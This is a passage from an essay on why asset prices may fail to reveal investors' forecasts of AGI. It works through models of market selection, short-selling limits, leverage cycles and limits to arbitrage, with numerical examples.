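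This probably weakens the influence of people who expect AGI soon. Many of them are unsure when it will arrive, which companies will profit, and whether governments will let shareholders keep the profits. An investor who expects the next ten years to resemble the last ten sees a narrower range of outcomes, so he has more influence on prices with the same capital.

The formula is also consistent with Halperin's view. An investor who halves her standard deviation through better research quadruples her weight, just as if she had quadrupled her risk tolerance. An investor who knew the value exactly would face no risk and would keep trading until the price matched it, like the informed trader Halperin described. But the weight depends on how uncertain investors feel, so an overconfident investor gets the same weight as a well-informed one who is equally confident.

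Real companies have shares that somebody must own, and investors want a discount for bearing the risk. If there are 1,000 shares in the example, the discount is 1,000 / 100 = $10, which lowers the price from $120 to $110. Risk tolerance also isn't the same as wealth. A pension fund manager who can't act on her view of AGI has no weight in this formula, even if her fund owns billions.

### How capital moves to better forecasters

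So far each side has had a fixed share of the capital, but bets transfer money from people who were wrong to people who were right. A trader who follows the Kelly rule multiplies her wealth by p / m if the event happens and by (1 − p) / (1 − m) if it doesn't. With the contract at 21.5 cents, believers who start with 30% of the capital would end up with 84% if AGI arrived by the deadline and 15% if it didn't.

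Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as Bayes' law, the rule for revising probabilities based on evidence. Each trader's share of the capital corresponds to the probability that she is right. The market price therefore responds to evidence even if no individual trader changes her mind. In one of their simulations, 100 traders started with equal wealth and kept fixed estimates of a repeated event's probability. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the traders who had put its probability at about two thirds were the richest, and the price had shifted as their share of the wealth grew.

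The speed of this learning depends on how much better the minority's forecasts are. Suppose the minority starts with 5% of the capital and bets on a series of separate events. It correctly gives each one a 70% chance, while the majority says 50%. Each time the event happens, the minority's capital relative to the majority's is multiplied by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and each time it fails to happen, by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The average growth in the logarithm of this ratio is

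0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082 per bet

To own half the capital, the minority must raise the ratio of its capital to the majority's from 1/19 to 1, an increase of ln 19 = 2.94 in the logarithm. That takes about 36 bets. But about one time in six, the event would happen in 22 or fewer of the 36 cases, leaving the minority with roughly 6% of the capital or less. If the correct probability were 55% instead of 70%, the minority would need about 590 bets.

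Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the market can forecast than its best trader. They measure error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what actually happened. Over any series of events, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of the capital that trader started with. If the best trader started with 5%, the limit is about 3.0, the same as the loss from giving a 5% chance to a single event that then happens.

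This result is impressive because it holds even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the market look bad. An extra loss of 3.0 is negligible when spread over hundreds of events. But the whole loss can fall on one event, and for someone interested in AGI, that event may matter more than all the others.

Halperin's side can also argue from the transfer of wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that if accurate forecasters become richer over time, an average weighted by wealth may predict better than one that counts everyone equally. On this account, the view backed by most capital deserves some deference because its owners have usually been right before. But most of them were right about things like company profits, inflation and interest rates, and it is unclear how much that skill helps with forecasting AGI. Many people also inherited their money or earned it outside the markets.

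### Whether mistaken investors lose their influence

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that irrational traders would consistently lose money and disappear, and so could not influence prices in the long run. Economists call this market selection. If market selection worked quickly, capital-weighted prices would rarely be wrong for long.

Theoretical support for Friedman is mixed. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) summarizes two earlier results that support him, by Sandroni in 2000 and by Blume and Easley in 2001. In those models, people spend some of their wealth over time, and traders with wrong beliefs eventually disappear from the market. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann had suggested in 1991 that mistaken traders might survive, because their mistakes could lead them to hold riskier portfolios that grow faster on average.

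Even if mistaken investors die out, it may take a very long time. Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that when investors differ only in their beliefs, those with incorrect beliefs about economic growth cannot survive in the limit, but the process is "excessively slow".

Under the Bayesian rule, capital can shift very slowly toward investors with better forecasts. Suppose a minority with 5% of the capital correctly expects shares to return 7% a year, while everyone else expects 5%, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A single year's return then gives almost no evidence of who is right. The logarithm of the minority's relative wealth grows on average by half the square of 2/20, or 0.005 a year, so by this rough calculation the minority would need nearly 600 years to own half the capital.

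Other differences between investors can easily cancel an advantage this small. In Yan's model, survival also depends on patience and risk aversion, and even slight differences in these can let an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong come to dominate the market. In the example above, the minority would not gain on the majority if it spent an extra 0.5% of its wealth each year.

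Believers in near-term AGI may be at a particular disadvantage. Besides saving less, they might borrow to fund philanthropy now, as Chow and colleagues suggest. Their share of capital could then shrink even if their forecast is right.

Friedman also argued that traders who had lost their money could no longer affect prices. Kogan and colleagues give an example in which a trader with almost no wealth still does. The economy has one risky asset, which will pay between $0 and $1, and a bond that is certain to pay $1. With only rational traders, the asset is worth half as much as the bond. The added trader spends his small wealth on claims that pay mainly when the asset does very badly. In those outcomes everyone else is nearly broke, so they value each remaining dollar extremely highly, and this trader has bought most of what is left. The bond therefore becomes much more attractive than the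 risky asset, whose price falls to about a quarter of the bond's.

The trader can roughly halve the price no matter how little wealth he has. In the paper's main model, a mistaken pessimist with logarithmic utility loses nearly all his wealth but probably still has a large effect on the price long afterwards. A later paper by Kogan, Ross and colleagues also treats survival and influence as separate questions. Whether traders with inaccurate forecasts survive depends on how large their errors are relative to their attitudes to risk.

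The poor trader in the example affects prices because he competes for money in outcomes where everyone else is desperate for it. A small group of AGI believers wouldn't have that advantage if AGI makes most investors very rich, because an extra dollar would matter little to those investors and skeptics would happily sell claims on that outcome. The mechanism could work for people who expect AI to cause an economic collapse that leaves investors poor but alive, but not for those who expect extinction, since nobody would be left to collect.

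### Why AGI would pay too late

Market selection rewards people after the event, so it is more useful for company earnings, which come out every quarter, than for AGI, which would arrive only once. Investors who predict one quarter's earnings well have more money to bet on the next.

Suppose the believers hold 5% of the capital, so the contract on AGI by the end of 2030 trades at 7.75 cents. If AGI arrives in 2030, their share rises to 39%. This gives them more influence over other prices, but it comes too late to improve the market's forecast of AGI, because by then the contract is worth $1 and everyone can see that AGI exists.

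Believers who are right can easily become poorer before AGI arrives. Suppose traders bet each January on whether AGI will arrive that year. Believers start with 5% of the capital and correctly put the chance at 10% a year, while skeptics put it at 1%. Each year without AGI multiplies the believers' capital relative to the skeptics' by 0.90 / 0.99, a loss of about 9%. After seven such years, which have a 48% chance of happening, the believers' share has fallen to 2.6% and the price has fallen from 1.45% to 1.24%. When AGI does arrive, their relative wealth is multiplied by ten. If the event could repeat, such gains would outweigh the losses and the price would move toward the correct 10%. But AGI arrives only once, and until then the price moves further from the true probability.

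Believers can do better if they also bet on nearer events, such as chip sales, AI test results or AI companies' share prices. Shulman observed in 2023 that bets on AI had done very well over the previous decade, but had not left the best-informed investors with a large share of the relevant capital. Such bets also shift capital from skeptics to believers only if they disagree about the nearer event. A skeptic who expects enormous demand for chips but no AGI will make as much money from chipmakers' shares as a believer.

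Believers can also profit before AGI arrives if other investors come to agree with them. If new evidence persuades the skeptics to raise their estimate from 5% to 30%, the contract rises from 7.75 cents to 31.5 cents, and early buyers can sell for about four times what they paid. But the skeptics' change of mind raises the price in this case, and the believers' profits mostly result from that correction. To correct the price themselves, believers would need more capital before the evidence arrived, either from earlier bets or from lenders and outside investors.

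## How borrowing and limits on short selling let a few investors set the price

The capital-weighted average assumes that both sides bet only their own money and that skeptics can sell as freely as believers can buy. But believers can often borrow, and a skeptic who owns no shares has to sell short. Many investors won't sell short because it is costly and risky, and many funds' rules forbid it.

### When pessimists stay out of the market

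The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when pessimists can't sell short, the price can reflect the opinion of the optimists alone. A pessimist who doesn't own the share can only decline to buy it, so he has the same effect on the price whether he thinks the share is slightly overpriced or worthless.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and 1,000 investors would each buy at most one. Their estimates of a share's value are spread evenly from $50 to $150. The price settles at $140, because exactly 100 investors think a share is worth more than that. The other 900 think $140 is too high, and the average estimate is $100. If every investor could also borrow one share and sell it, the price would fall to $95, with 550 investors owning shares and 450 having sold short.

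Without short selling, more disagreement raises the price. If the estimates ran from $0 to $200, the average would still be $100, but the price would rise from $140 to $180.

The effect depends on how many shares the optimists have to hold. If the company had 600 shares instead of 100, the price would have to fall to $90, below the average estimate, to attract enough buyers. A few thousand enthusiasts can therefore set the price of a small company, but the large AI and chip companies are worth trillions of dollars. Shulman's objection that believers could afford only a small part of these industries applies here too.

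Miller's argument also depends on optimists trusting their own estimates. A buyer at $140 might lower her estimate if she realized that 900 people had considered the share and decided not to buy it. Traders in Milgrom and Stokey's model similarly learn from each other's willingness to bet.

### Paying for the chance to resell

Miller's optimists pay what they think the share is worth. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that investors may pay more than that if they expect to resell to someone more optimistic.

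In their example, a share pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each year, and a dollar next year is worth 75 cents today. Nobody can sell short. One group of investors, who could be called contrarians, think a dividend is less likely after a year that had one. The other group, trend followers, think it is more likely.

| | Contrarians | Trend followers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dividend next year, after a year without one | 1/2 | 1/3 |
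| Chance of a dividend next year, after a year with one | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Value of keeping the share forever, after a year without a dividend | $1.33 | $1.45 |
| Value of keeping the share forever, after a year with a dividend | $1.22 | $1.91 |

If investors had to keep the share forever, trend followers would outbid contrarians in both situations, paying $1.45 after a year without a dividend and $1.91 after a year with one. But a contrarian who can resell could buy at $1.45, wait for the next dividend, and then sell to a trend follower for $1.91. That plan is worth $1.75 to her, so contrarians bid the price after a year without a dividend up to at least $1.75. Trend followers can now count on selling to contrarians at that price when a dividend is missed, which makes the share worth at least $2.03 to them after a year with a dividend. The bidding stops at about $1.85 after a year without a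 dividend and $2.08 after a year with one. Both prices are higher than anyone would pay to keep the share forever.

These investors all have the same information, and each acts sensibly given their own beliefs. Harrison and Kreps assumed that each group had unlimited money, but they argued that they could relax any assumption except the ban on short selling without changing the result much. They expected some speculation to remain even without the ban.

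AI share prices are harder to interpret when investors buy shares to resell them. An investor who thinks AGI is decades away might still buy a chipmaker's shares at a price she considers too high, because she expects the next impressive AI model to bring in buyers who will pay more. The price then partly reflects her forecast of what other investors will pay.

### How borrowing changes the marginal buyer

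In his comments on *Monetary Policy and Stock Market Booms*, Geanakoplos (2010) imagines all investors in a line, from the most optimistic at the top to the most pessimistic at the bottom. Those above some point buy, those below it sell, and the marginal buyer at that point determines the price. If the people at the top can borrow more, fewer of them are needed to hold all the assets, so the marginal buyer is more optimistic and the price is higher, although nobody has changed their mind. He assumes there is no short selling.

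*Content Review (Leverage Cycles)*, a set of university slides, contains a small version of this model. An asset will pay either $1 or 20 cents. Each investor starts with $1 in cash and one unit of the asset, and cares only about expected profit. Their estimates of the probability that the asset will pay $1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An investor who puts the probability at h values the asset at 0.2 + 0.8h dollars, so the average valuation is 60 cents.

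Suppose the marginal buyer puts the probability at h and the price is p. The fraction of investors above her is 1 − h, and they spend all their cash. The fraction below her is h, and they sell everything they own. The market clears when

1 − h = p × h

The marginal investor is indifferent between buying and selling at the current price, so p must also equal her valuation, 0.2 + 0.8h. Solving the two equations gives h = 0.60 and p = 0.68. The most optimistic 40% of investors own all of the asset, and the price is 8 cents above the average valuation.

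Now suppose that buyers can borrow 20 cents against each unit. Lenders are happy to do this because the asset will never be worth less. The buyers end up with all the units, so their loans add 0.2 to the money they can spend:

1 − h + 0.2 = p × h

The solution is h = 0.69 and p = 0.75. The most optimistic 31% of investors now own all of the asset, and the price has risen by 7 cents. With no limit on borrowing, the most optimistic investor, who is certain that the asset will pay $1, would bid the price up to $1.

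### What happens when lenders withdraw

The same model can show what happens if lenders demand repayment. With 1,000 investors, the 314 most optimistic own all 1,000 units, owe $200 and have no cash, so they have to sell. The next most optimistic investors have about $1.75 each, their original dollar plus the 75 cents they received for their own unit, so it takes 114 of them to provide $200. The least optimistic of these new buyers puts the probability of the high payment at 57%, so the price falls to about 66 cents.

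The price is now lower than if nobody had ever borrowed, even though nothing has happened to the asset itself. The optimists bought units at 75 cents and had to sell them at 66, and because of that loss they can afford to hold fewer units.

Lenders usually withdraw because of bad news, and the news itself makes the price fall further. If the news had also taken 10 cents off everyone's valuation, the price would have fallen 19 cents, from 75 to 56, almost twice the drop in valuations. *Liquidity, Default and Crashes* (Geanakoplos 2001) describes how bad news reduces the wealth of the asset's keenest buyers and, if it also makes a default seem possible sooner, leads lenders to demand more collateral. Other assets can crash as well, even if their own chance of default hasn't changed.

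In the 2010 comments, Geanakoplos applies this to the US housing boom. Among the half of subprime and similar borrowers who put down the least, the average down payment fell from 14% in 2000 to 2.7% in the second quarter of 2006. House prices rose 90% over those years and peaked in the same quarter. He concludes that easy borrowing, more than irrational enthusiasm, drove the boom. The timing fits, but optimism could instead have led to the easy borrowing, because lenders who expect house prices to keep rising will accept smaller down payments.

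His evidence on mortgage bonds is somewhat better. The down payment that dealers required on highly rated bonds was 5% in 2006 and began to rise in 2007, before the bonds' prices started falling in 2008. But dealers may have raised it because they already expected losses. The figures also come from a hedge fund he works with.

Leverage also changes who has money later. In *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (2023), how much optimists can borrow depends on how wealth is divided among people with different beliefs, and that division changes over time. Prices and borrowing are both high in booms and low in crises. A minority that borrows to bet on AI can therefore gain or lose capital much faster than it could with the bets in the previous section. The Situational Awareness fund, which bet on near-term AGI, went through a forced sale in July 2026.

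### Which kinds of optimism lenders will finance

Optimists have to borrow from less optimistic people, who decide how much to lend based on their own view of the collateral. The economist Alp Simsek showed in 2013 that this makes some kinds of optimism much easier to finance than others. Borrowers' optimism has little effect on the price if they disagree with lenders mainly about how likely a bad outcome is, but it can have a large effect if they disagree about how likely a very good outcome is compared with an ordinary one.

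Suppose an asset costs $100 and will be worth $50, $100 or $150. Clara and Dora both think it is worth $110 on average, for different reasons:

| | Chance of $50 | Chance of $100 | Chance of $150 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 30% | 40% | 30% | $100 |
| Clara | 10% | 60% | 30% | $110 |
| Dora | 30% | 20% | 50% | $110 |

Each woman offers to repay $100 later, with the asset as the only security. If the asset is then worth $50, she hands it over and owes nothing more. Lenders expect to receive 0.3 × $50 + 0.7 × $100 = $85, so they lend $85 if interest is zero.

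Dora agrees with the lenders about the chance of a crash, so she also expects to repay $85 on average and considers the loan fair. Clara expects to repay $95, so she thinks the loan costs $10 too much, which cancels the $10 she expected to gain from the asset. She can still borrow $50 on fair terms, since the asset will always be worth at least that much, but Dora can finance a much larger purchase.

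AGI believers who buy chip shares are often more like Dora. They may accept that AI companies could crash, and disagree with lenders mostly about how high profits could go. Simsek's result suggests that lenders would lend fairly readily to optimists of this kind. However, Dora's lenders wait until the outcome is known, while a broker who lends against shares may make a margin call after any bad month, long before AGI could arrive.

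The argument survives when short selling is possible, because pessimists who borrow the asset must put up collateral too.

### Do shares that people disagree about cost too much?

If Miller was right, shares that investors disagree about should be too expensive and earn poor returns afterwards. In 2002, Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina tested this on US shares from 1983 to 2000. Each month, they sorted the shares into five groups by how widely analysts' earnings forecasts for each company varied, which they used as a measure of disagreement. The group with the most disagreement returned about 9.5% a year less than the group with the least. The gap was largest among small companies and those whose shares had done badly over the past year.

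That is a large difference in the direction Miller predicted. But forecasts can vary widely because analysts disagree or because each of them is unsure. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* used a measure of disagreement designed to exclude the analysts' uncertainty and found that shares with more disagreement had higher returns, not lower. Scherbina had also found the original pattern among companies in the S&P index, whose shares are easier to short, which makes limits on short selling a less likely cause.

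Later work on returns around earnings announcements likewise attributed most of the original pattern to uncertainty. It found the effect Miller described among the companies most likely to be hard to short, but those companies made up only 3.5% of the sample.

Steven Kaplan and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in a 2013 experiment. They made randomly chosen hard-to-borrow shares available for lending, which should have lowered those shares' prices by making them easier to short, but they found no fall. The added supply may have been too small to matter, but the result still counts against a strong version of Miller's theory.

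The evidence for Miller's theory is strongest for companies whose shares are hard to borrow. Shares in the largest chipmakers are usually easy to borrow, so their prices may also reflect the views of less enthusiastic investors.

Hong and Sraer (2016) argue in *Speculative Betas* that when investors disagree about the whole stock market's prospects, they disagree most about the shares that rise and fall most with the market, and limits on short selling then make these shares too expensive. Disagreement about whether AI will transform the economy could push up the prices of AI-related shares as a group in the same way, even if investors mostly agree about the individual companies.

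### Which AGI bets need a short sale

*Towards a microeconomic theory of the finance-driven business cycle* (2013) observes that optimists can usually borrow to bet more easily than pessimists can. But a person who is optimistic about AI may be pessimistic about other assets:

| Price change the believer expects | What the believer does | What a skeptic does to oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shares rise | Buys them | Sells shares he owns, or sells short |
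| Long-term bonds fall | Sells bonds she owns, or sells short | Buys them |
| Shares of companies that AI would displace fall | Sells shares she owns, or sells short | Buys them |

A believer can buy chip shares through an ordinary brokerage account, and a skeptic who owns none will probably stay out. The positions are reversed for 30-year bonds. A believer who owns none can refuse to buy them, but the price then depends on the people who want them most, including pension funds and investors who expect slow growth.

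The same belief in AGI could therefore raise chip share prices well before it affected interest rates. If so, high chip share prices would be weak evidence that most investors expected AGI, and low real rates would be weak evidence that none did.

How much this asymmetry matters depends on how hard the asset is to short. A hedge fund can bet against US government bonds fairly easily with futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. Shorting a small company that AI threatens may be much harder. New kinds of contract can also help the pessimists. Geanakoplos has pointed out that before the financial crisis of 2007–08, credit default swaps gave people a way to bet against the housing market with borrowed money. These contracts pay out when a borrower defaults. So the asymmetry probably does more to explain why small investors have little effect on bond prices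 than why hedge funds have little effect.

### Wrong prices that offer no profit

In 2017 Yudkowsky used an invented town called Boomville to explain how a price can be wrong without giving anyone a way to profit. About 10,000 of its houses are for sale. Twenty thousand foolish buyers think prices can only go up, and 10,000 hedge fund managers think the local oil business may collapse and bring house prices down. The foolish buyers bid against each other until half of them give up. The managers can see that prices are too high, but they can only refuse to buy, because they can't borrow a house, sell it and buy it back later.

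Boomville's prices are inefficient, because public information shows that they will probably fall. But they are not exploitable, because an outsider can't profit from knowing this. Only people who already own a house there can benefit, by selling it. If a house were too cheap, any of the managers could buy it, so we should expect many overpriced houses in Boomville and very few underpriced ones. Houses on low-lying coasts may be a real example, if the buyers least worried about flooding set the price.

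Nathanson and Zwick (2017), in *Arrested Development*, point out that houses are awkward to speculate on because renting them out is less efficient than living in them. Undeveloped land is easier to speculate on, so optimists can have a larger effect on prices where there is plenty of it. Pessimists can short the shares of home builders, although those shares track the national housing market more closely than house prices in any one town.

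Fees and limits can have the same effect as a ban on short selling. At one point in the 2016 US presidential election, the betting site PredictIt put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60%, while Betfair, a larger international site, put it at 80%. Buying Clinton at 60 cents on one site and Donald Trump at 20 cents on the other would have turned 80 cents into a dollar whoever won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and allowed at most $850 on each contract. Yudkowsky calculated that he could expect to make about $30 after taxes by buying Clinton contracts there, and he couldn't legally use Betfair. At least one of the prices was wrong, but correcting it wasn't worth his time.

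Chow and colleagues' argument that skilled traders wouldn't leave billions of dollars unclaimed applies only to prices that traders can exploit. If AGI is coming soon and AI companies' shares are too cheap, anyone who knows this can buy them, so the argument is strong. It is weaker if the shares are too expensive, particularly for private companies, whose shares outsiders can't short. Government bonds are easier to bet against than houses in Boomville, so low real rates are harder to dismiss than Boomville's house prices. The exception is if a fund that shorted bonds would run out of money or patience before the rest of the market agreed with it.

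## Why a correct minority can fail to move a price

Investors with the right forecast, plenty of capital and an easy way to bet against the market can still fail to correct the price if they lose the capital before the forecast comes true. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows how this can happen even when a bet is certain to pay off in the end. Suppose identical contracts for German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. The prices must eventually meet, and she will then have made 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 first, the exchange there charges her 5,000 marks, and if she can't raise the money, she has to close her position at a loss.

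Someone who shorts government bonds because she expects AGI faces a similar danger for much longer, with no guaranteed profit at the end. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that rates could move against her before correcting, and that she might be unable to renew her position. They mention a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds that would lose 60% of its value if real rates rose by three percentage points, and a short seller would gain what the fund lost. By the same arithmetic, the fund would gain about 10% if real rates fell by half a point, and a trader who had shorted three times her own capital would lose about 30% of it.

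### When a wrong price gets worse first

Noise trader risk is the danger that the mistaken beliefs behind a wrong price will become more extreme before they fade. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that this risk can keep a price wrong even when the asset itself has no risk.

"Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets" models two assets that pay the same dividend forever. Anyone can exchange the safe asset for $1 at any time, so it always costs $1. The other asset is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what people will pay for it. Some investors are noise traders, who overestimate or underestimate next year's price by a random amount. The others know that the two assets are equally good, but they have to sell after a year, so they worry about what the noise traders will think by then.

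Suppose the noise traders are right on average and happen to be right this year. The price of the second asset is then

1 − 2γμ²σ² / (r(1 + r)²)

where μ is the fraction of investors who are noise traders, σ is the standard deviation of their error, r is the interest rate, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. If r is 5%, a fifth of investors are noise traders, their typical error is 20 cents and γ is 1, the asset costs about 94 cents. If their typical error is 40 cents, it costs about 77 cents. Everyone could see that it pays the same as an asset worth $1, but nobody wants to bet heavily on the difference when next year's buyers are so unpredictable. Noise traders, as De Long and colleagues put it, "create their own space".

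Noise traders who are moderately too optimistic may even earn more than the people betting against them, because they collect more of the reward for bearing a risk they created. De Long and colleagues caution that such risky holdings could still leave most noise traders poor.

The result depends on how long investors can wait. If they could hold the asset for longer than other investors' mistakes last, they would buy when it was cheap, sell when it recovered, and bring the price close to $1. The result also depends on the mistakes affecting the whole market. An investor who finds a hundred unrelated mistakes can make a small bet on each, and gains on some will mostly offset setbacks on others. A believer in near-term AGI can't spread her risk so easily, because a change in opinion about AGI could move long-term bonds and AI shares at the same time.

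Many skeptics about AGI have reasons for their view, so they aren't noise traders in the strict sense. But that makes little difference to a believer who has to sell next year. One disappointing AI model could make the skeptics more confident, and the believer would lose money even if AGI was still on schedule.

### Money that leaves after losses

Most professional investors expect to live for decades, but they may still need to sell within a year. Shleifer and Vishny's explanation is that the people who understand a trade are usually investing somebody else's money. Their clients are wealthy individuals, banks and endowments who see the results but can't easily judge the strategy.

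After a loss, the client has to guess whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent. Suppose the client initially thinks the manager is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and that a skilled manager has a 10% chance of a terrible year while an unskilled one has a 30% chance. After one terrible year, the client should think there is a 25% chance that the manager is skilled. Taking the money out is then sensible, even if the manager was right and the trade is now better than before because the price has moved further from the true value.

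Shleifer and Vishny's model follows one asset over three dates. Its true value, V, is 1, and everyone learns this at date 3. Until then, pessimistic noise traders hold the price down by an amount S, the selling pressure. A fund that knows the true value has invested all its capital, F, in the asset. At each of the first two dates, the price is

p = V − S + F

At date 1, the selling pressure is 0.3 and the fund's capital is 0.2, so the price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90.

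At date 2, the selling pressure rises to 0.4. The fund loses money, and its clients react to the loss. Its new capital is

F₂ = F₁ × (1 − a × L)

where F₁ is its capital at date 1, L is the fraction it has lost since then, and a is how sensitive its clients are to losses. If a is 1, clients leave what remains in the fund, so a 10% loss shrinks it by 10%. If a is 3, they withdraw so much that the same loss shrinks it by 30%. The fund's withdrawals lower the price and the lower price increases its losses, so one has to solve the two equations together:

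| What clients do after the loss | Fund's capital at date 2 | Price at date 2 | Share of the asset the fund owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the lost money | 0.20 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Leave the rest alone (a = 1) | 0.17 | 0.77 | 22% |
| Withdraw a little (a = 1.2) | 0.16 | 0.76 | 21% |
| Withdraw a lot (a = 3) | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The fund owned 22% of the asset at date 1. If clients replace its losses, it buys more as the price falls, as an informed trader would be expected to. If clients are very sensitive to losses, the price falls by a third, they withdraw all their remaining money, and the fund must sell its whole holding. The price is then the same as if nobody had known the true value. The fund has no money left to buy at 0.60, even though it understood that doing so would return 67% by date 3.

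A manager who expects this will bet less initially. When a is 1.2, Shleifer and Vishny calculate that the fund should invest everything only if the chance of heavier selling is below about 35%. If the chance is 50%, the fund keeps 13% of its capital in cash, and the price at date 1 is 0.87 instead of 0.90. When a is 3, the threshold for investing everything falls to about 17%.

The same sensitivity can speed up a correction once it has begun. If the selling pressure had eased to 0.25 instead of rising, the price would have been 0.95 with the fund's capital held constant. With a = 3, the fund's profits would have attracted enough new money to bring the price to 1. A fund that bets on AGI could therefore gain influence quickly while AI shares are rising and lose it as quickly when they fall.

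Funds can protect themselves by making clients agree not to withdraw for one to three years. But Shleifer and Vishny argue that clients dislike such agreements because they could be stuck with a bad manager, and that lenders can often demand repayment anyway. A manager may also sell voluntarily for fear that another bad month will drive clients away. The risk of having to sell early is greatest for new funds, including any founded to bet on AGI, because they have no track record to reassure clients or lenders.

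A stronger objection is that other investors could buy whatever the struggling fund sells. An investor who manages only her own money has no clients to lose, and a few billionaires who expected AGI could hold out for years. Shleifer and Vishny accept that such investors could undo the effect of the fund's sales, but argue that in practice outsiders rarely know enough about a specialized market to step in, and that most insiders will have already invested their money by the time the price is furthest from the true value.

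The paper's real-world example is US bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Funds that specialized in cheap shares bought heavily as prices fell, lost most of their clients' money as prices kept falling, and had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of those funds no longer existed. The paper gives no figures for this, so the example works better as an illustration than as a test.

There is slightly better evidence that good strategies can look bad for years. Shares that are cheap compared with a company's earnings or assets have historically beaten the market, but Shleifer and Vishny report that these shares did so in only about 60% of one-year periods. They beat it much more often over five-year periods. A client who judged managers after one year would often have dismissed the ones following the better strategy.

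Shleifer and Vishny also point out that hedge funds do much of their trading in bonds, partly because a bond's payments are almost certain and traders can calculate what one bond should cost compared with another. This doesn't clearly support Chow and colleagues' trust in bond prices, because a trader who expects AGI and therefore thinks all long-term real rates are too low can't rely on comparing one bond with another. In this respect, her bet is more like a bet on the whole stock market.

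### Why traders wait for each other

The fund in Shleifer and Vishny's model has too little money to correct the price alone. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), skilled traders together have enough money to correct the price, but each prefers to wait.

In their model, a share price rises quickly, at first for good reasons. At some date that nobody can observe, it begins to exceed what the share is worth. Skilled traders notice this one after another, and none knows whether she noticed earlier or later than the others. The price crashes once a certain fraction of them have sold. A trader who sells long before the crash misses most of the gains, and one who still holds the share when the price crashes loses them.

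Suppose the price is rising by 20% a year while cash earns 5%. A trader who holds the share instead of cash for another month earns about 1.25% more. If a crash would cost her 30%, she should keep the share as long as she thinks the chance of a crash that month is below 1.25 / 30, or about 4%.

If all the traders had noticed the problem at once, each would try to sell slightly before the others, and the price would fall right away. But suppose it takes two years for all of them to notice, and half must sell to cause a crash. In equilibrium, each trader waits the same length of time after noticing before she sells. If the price hasn't crashed by then, she knows that at most half the traders noticed before her, so the crash will come within the next year. If every date in that year is about equally likely, the chance of a crash in the next month is one in twelve. She breaks even if she would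 lose 12 times as much in a crash as the 1.25% she gains by holding for a month, which is 15%. The price therefore keeps rising until a crash would cut it by about 15%. If the traders took four years to notice, the figure would be about 30%.

Waiting also makes sense for someone who wants to short government bonds. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) found that traders who pay a cost to hold a position, and don't know when others will act, delay their trades rather than correct the price immediately. A believer who shorts bonds in 2027 may have to pay to hold her position for several years if the other believers don't join her until 2031. If they all reason this way, interest rates could stay low even though the believers have enough money to raise them together.

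Public news can end the wait because everyone can act on it at the same time. Prices may then move much further than the news justifies. An impressive AI result could raise interest rates even if believers learned almost nothing new from it, because each of them expected the others to trade on it.

During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, fund managers could lose by selling technology shares too late or by refusing to buy them. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that the shares were overvalued but expected them to keep rising. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, and he resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. Julian Robertson of Tiger, another hedge fund, had refused to buy technology shares. His fund could not keep up with investors who owned them, and he closed it.

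Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, studied hedge funds more generally, using their quarterly reports of the US shares they owned from 1998 to 2000. The funds invested heavily in technology shares and profited as prices rose. They then cut their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, avoiding much of the downturn. Stanford GSB (2005), the business school where Nagel taught, summarized the study as finding that managers were well aware that investors were overexcited about technology.

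The well-timed sales support that reading, although a manager can predict which company will disappoint next without believing that the whole industry is overpriced. Either way, some of the most skilled investors helped hold prices up, which counts against Halperin's account that informed traders push prices toward the true value. His side can fairly reply that technology shares eventually fell, and that a delay of two or three years doesn't matter much to someone estimating a company's long-run value. But if AGI is five years away, a delay that long would take up about half the time in which a correct price could serve as a warning.

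### What waiting costs

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI exists by a certain date costs 20 cents, and a believer correctly puts the chance at 60%. If other investors come to agree with her within a year, she can sell it for 60 cents and make 200%. If they don't change their minds until the deadline, she still expects to get back three times what she paid, but that comes to only 11.6% a year, compounded, on a ten-year contract and 5.6% on a twenty-year one.

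| Years until the price corrects or the contract pays | Expected return per year | Most she would pay if she wants 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% | 56 cents |
| 2 | 73% | 51 cents |
| 5 | 25% | 41 cents |
| 10 | 11.6% | 28 cents |
| 20 | 5.6% | 13 cents |

A contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives within twenty years might cost 20 cents. An investor who puts the chance at 60% thinks AGI is three times as likely as the price seems to imply, but she also sees a 40% chance of losing everything she paid if she holds the contract to the deadline. Her expected return is about 5.6% a year, so she won't buy if she wants 8% for taking that risk. If every investor put the chance at 60% and wanted 5.6% a year, the contract would still cost 20 cents.

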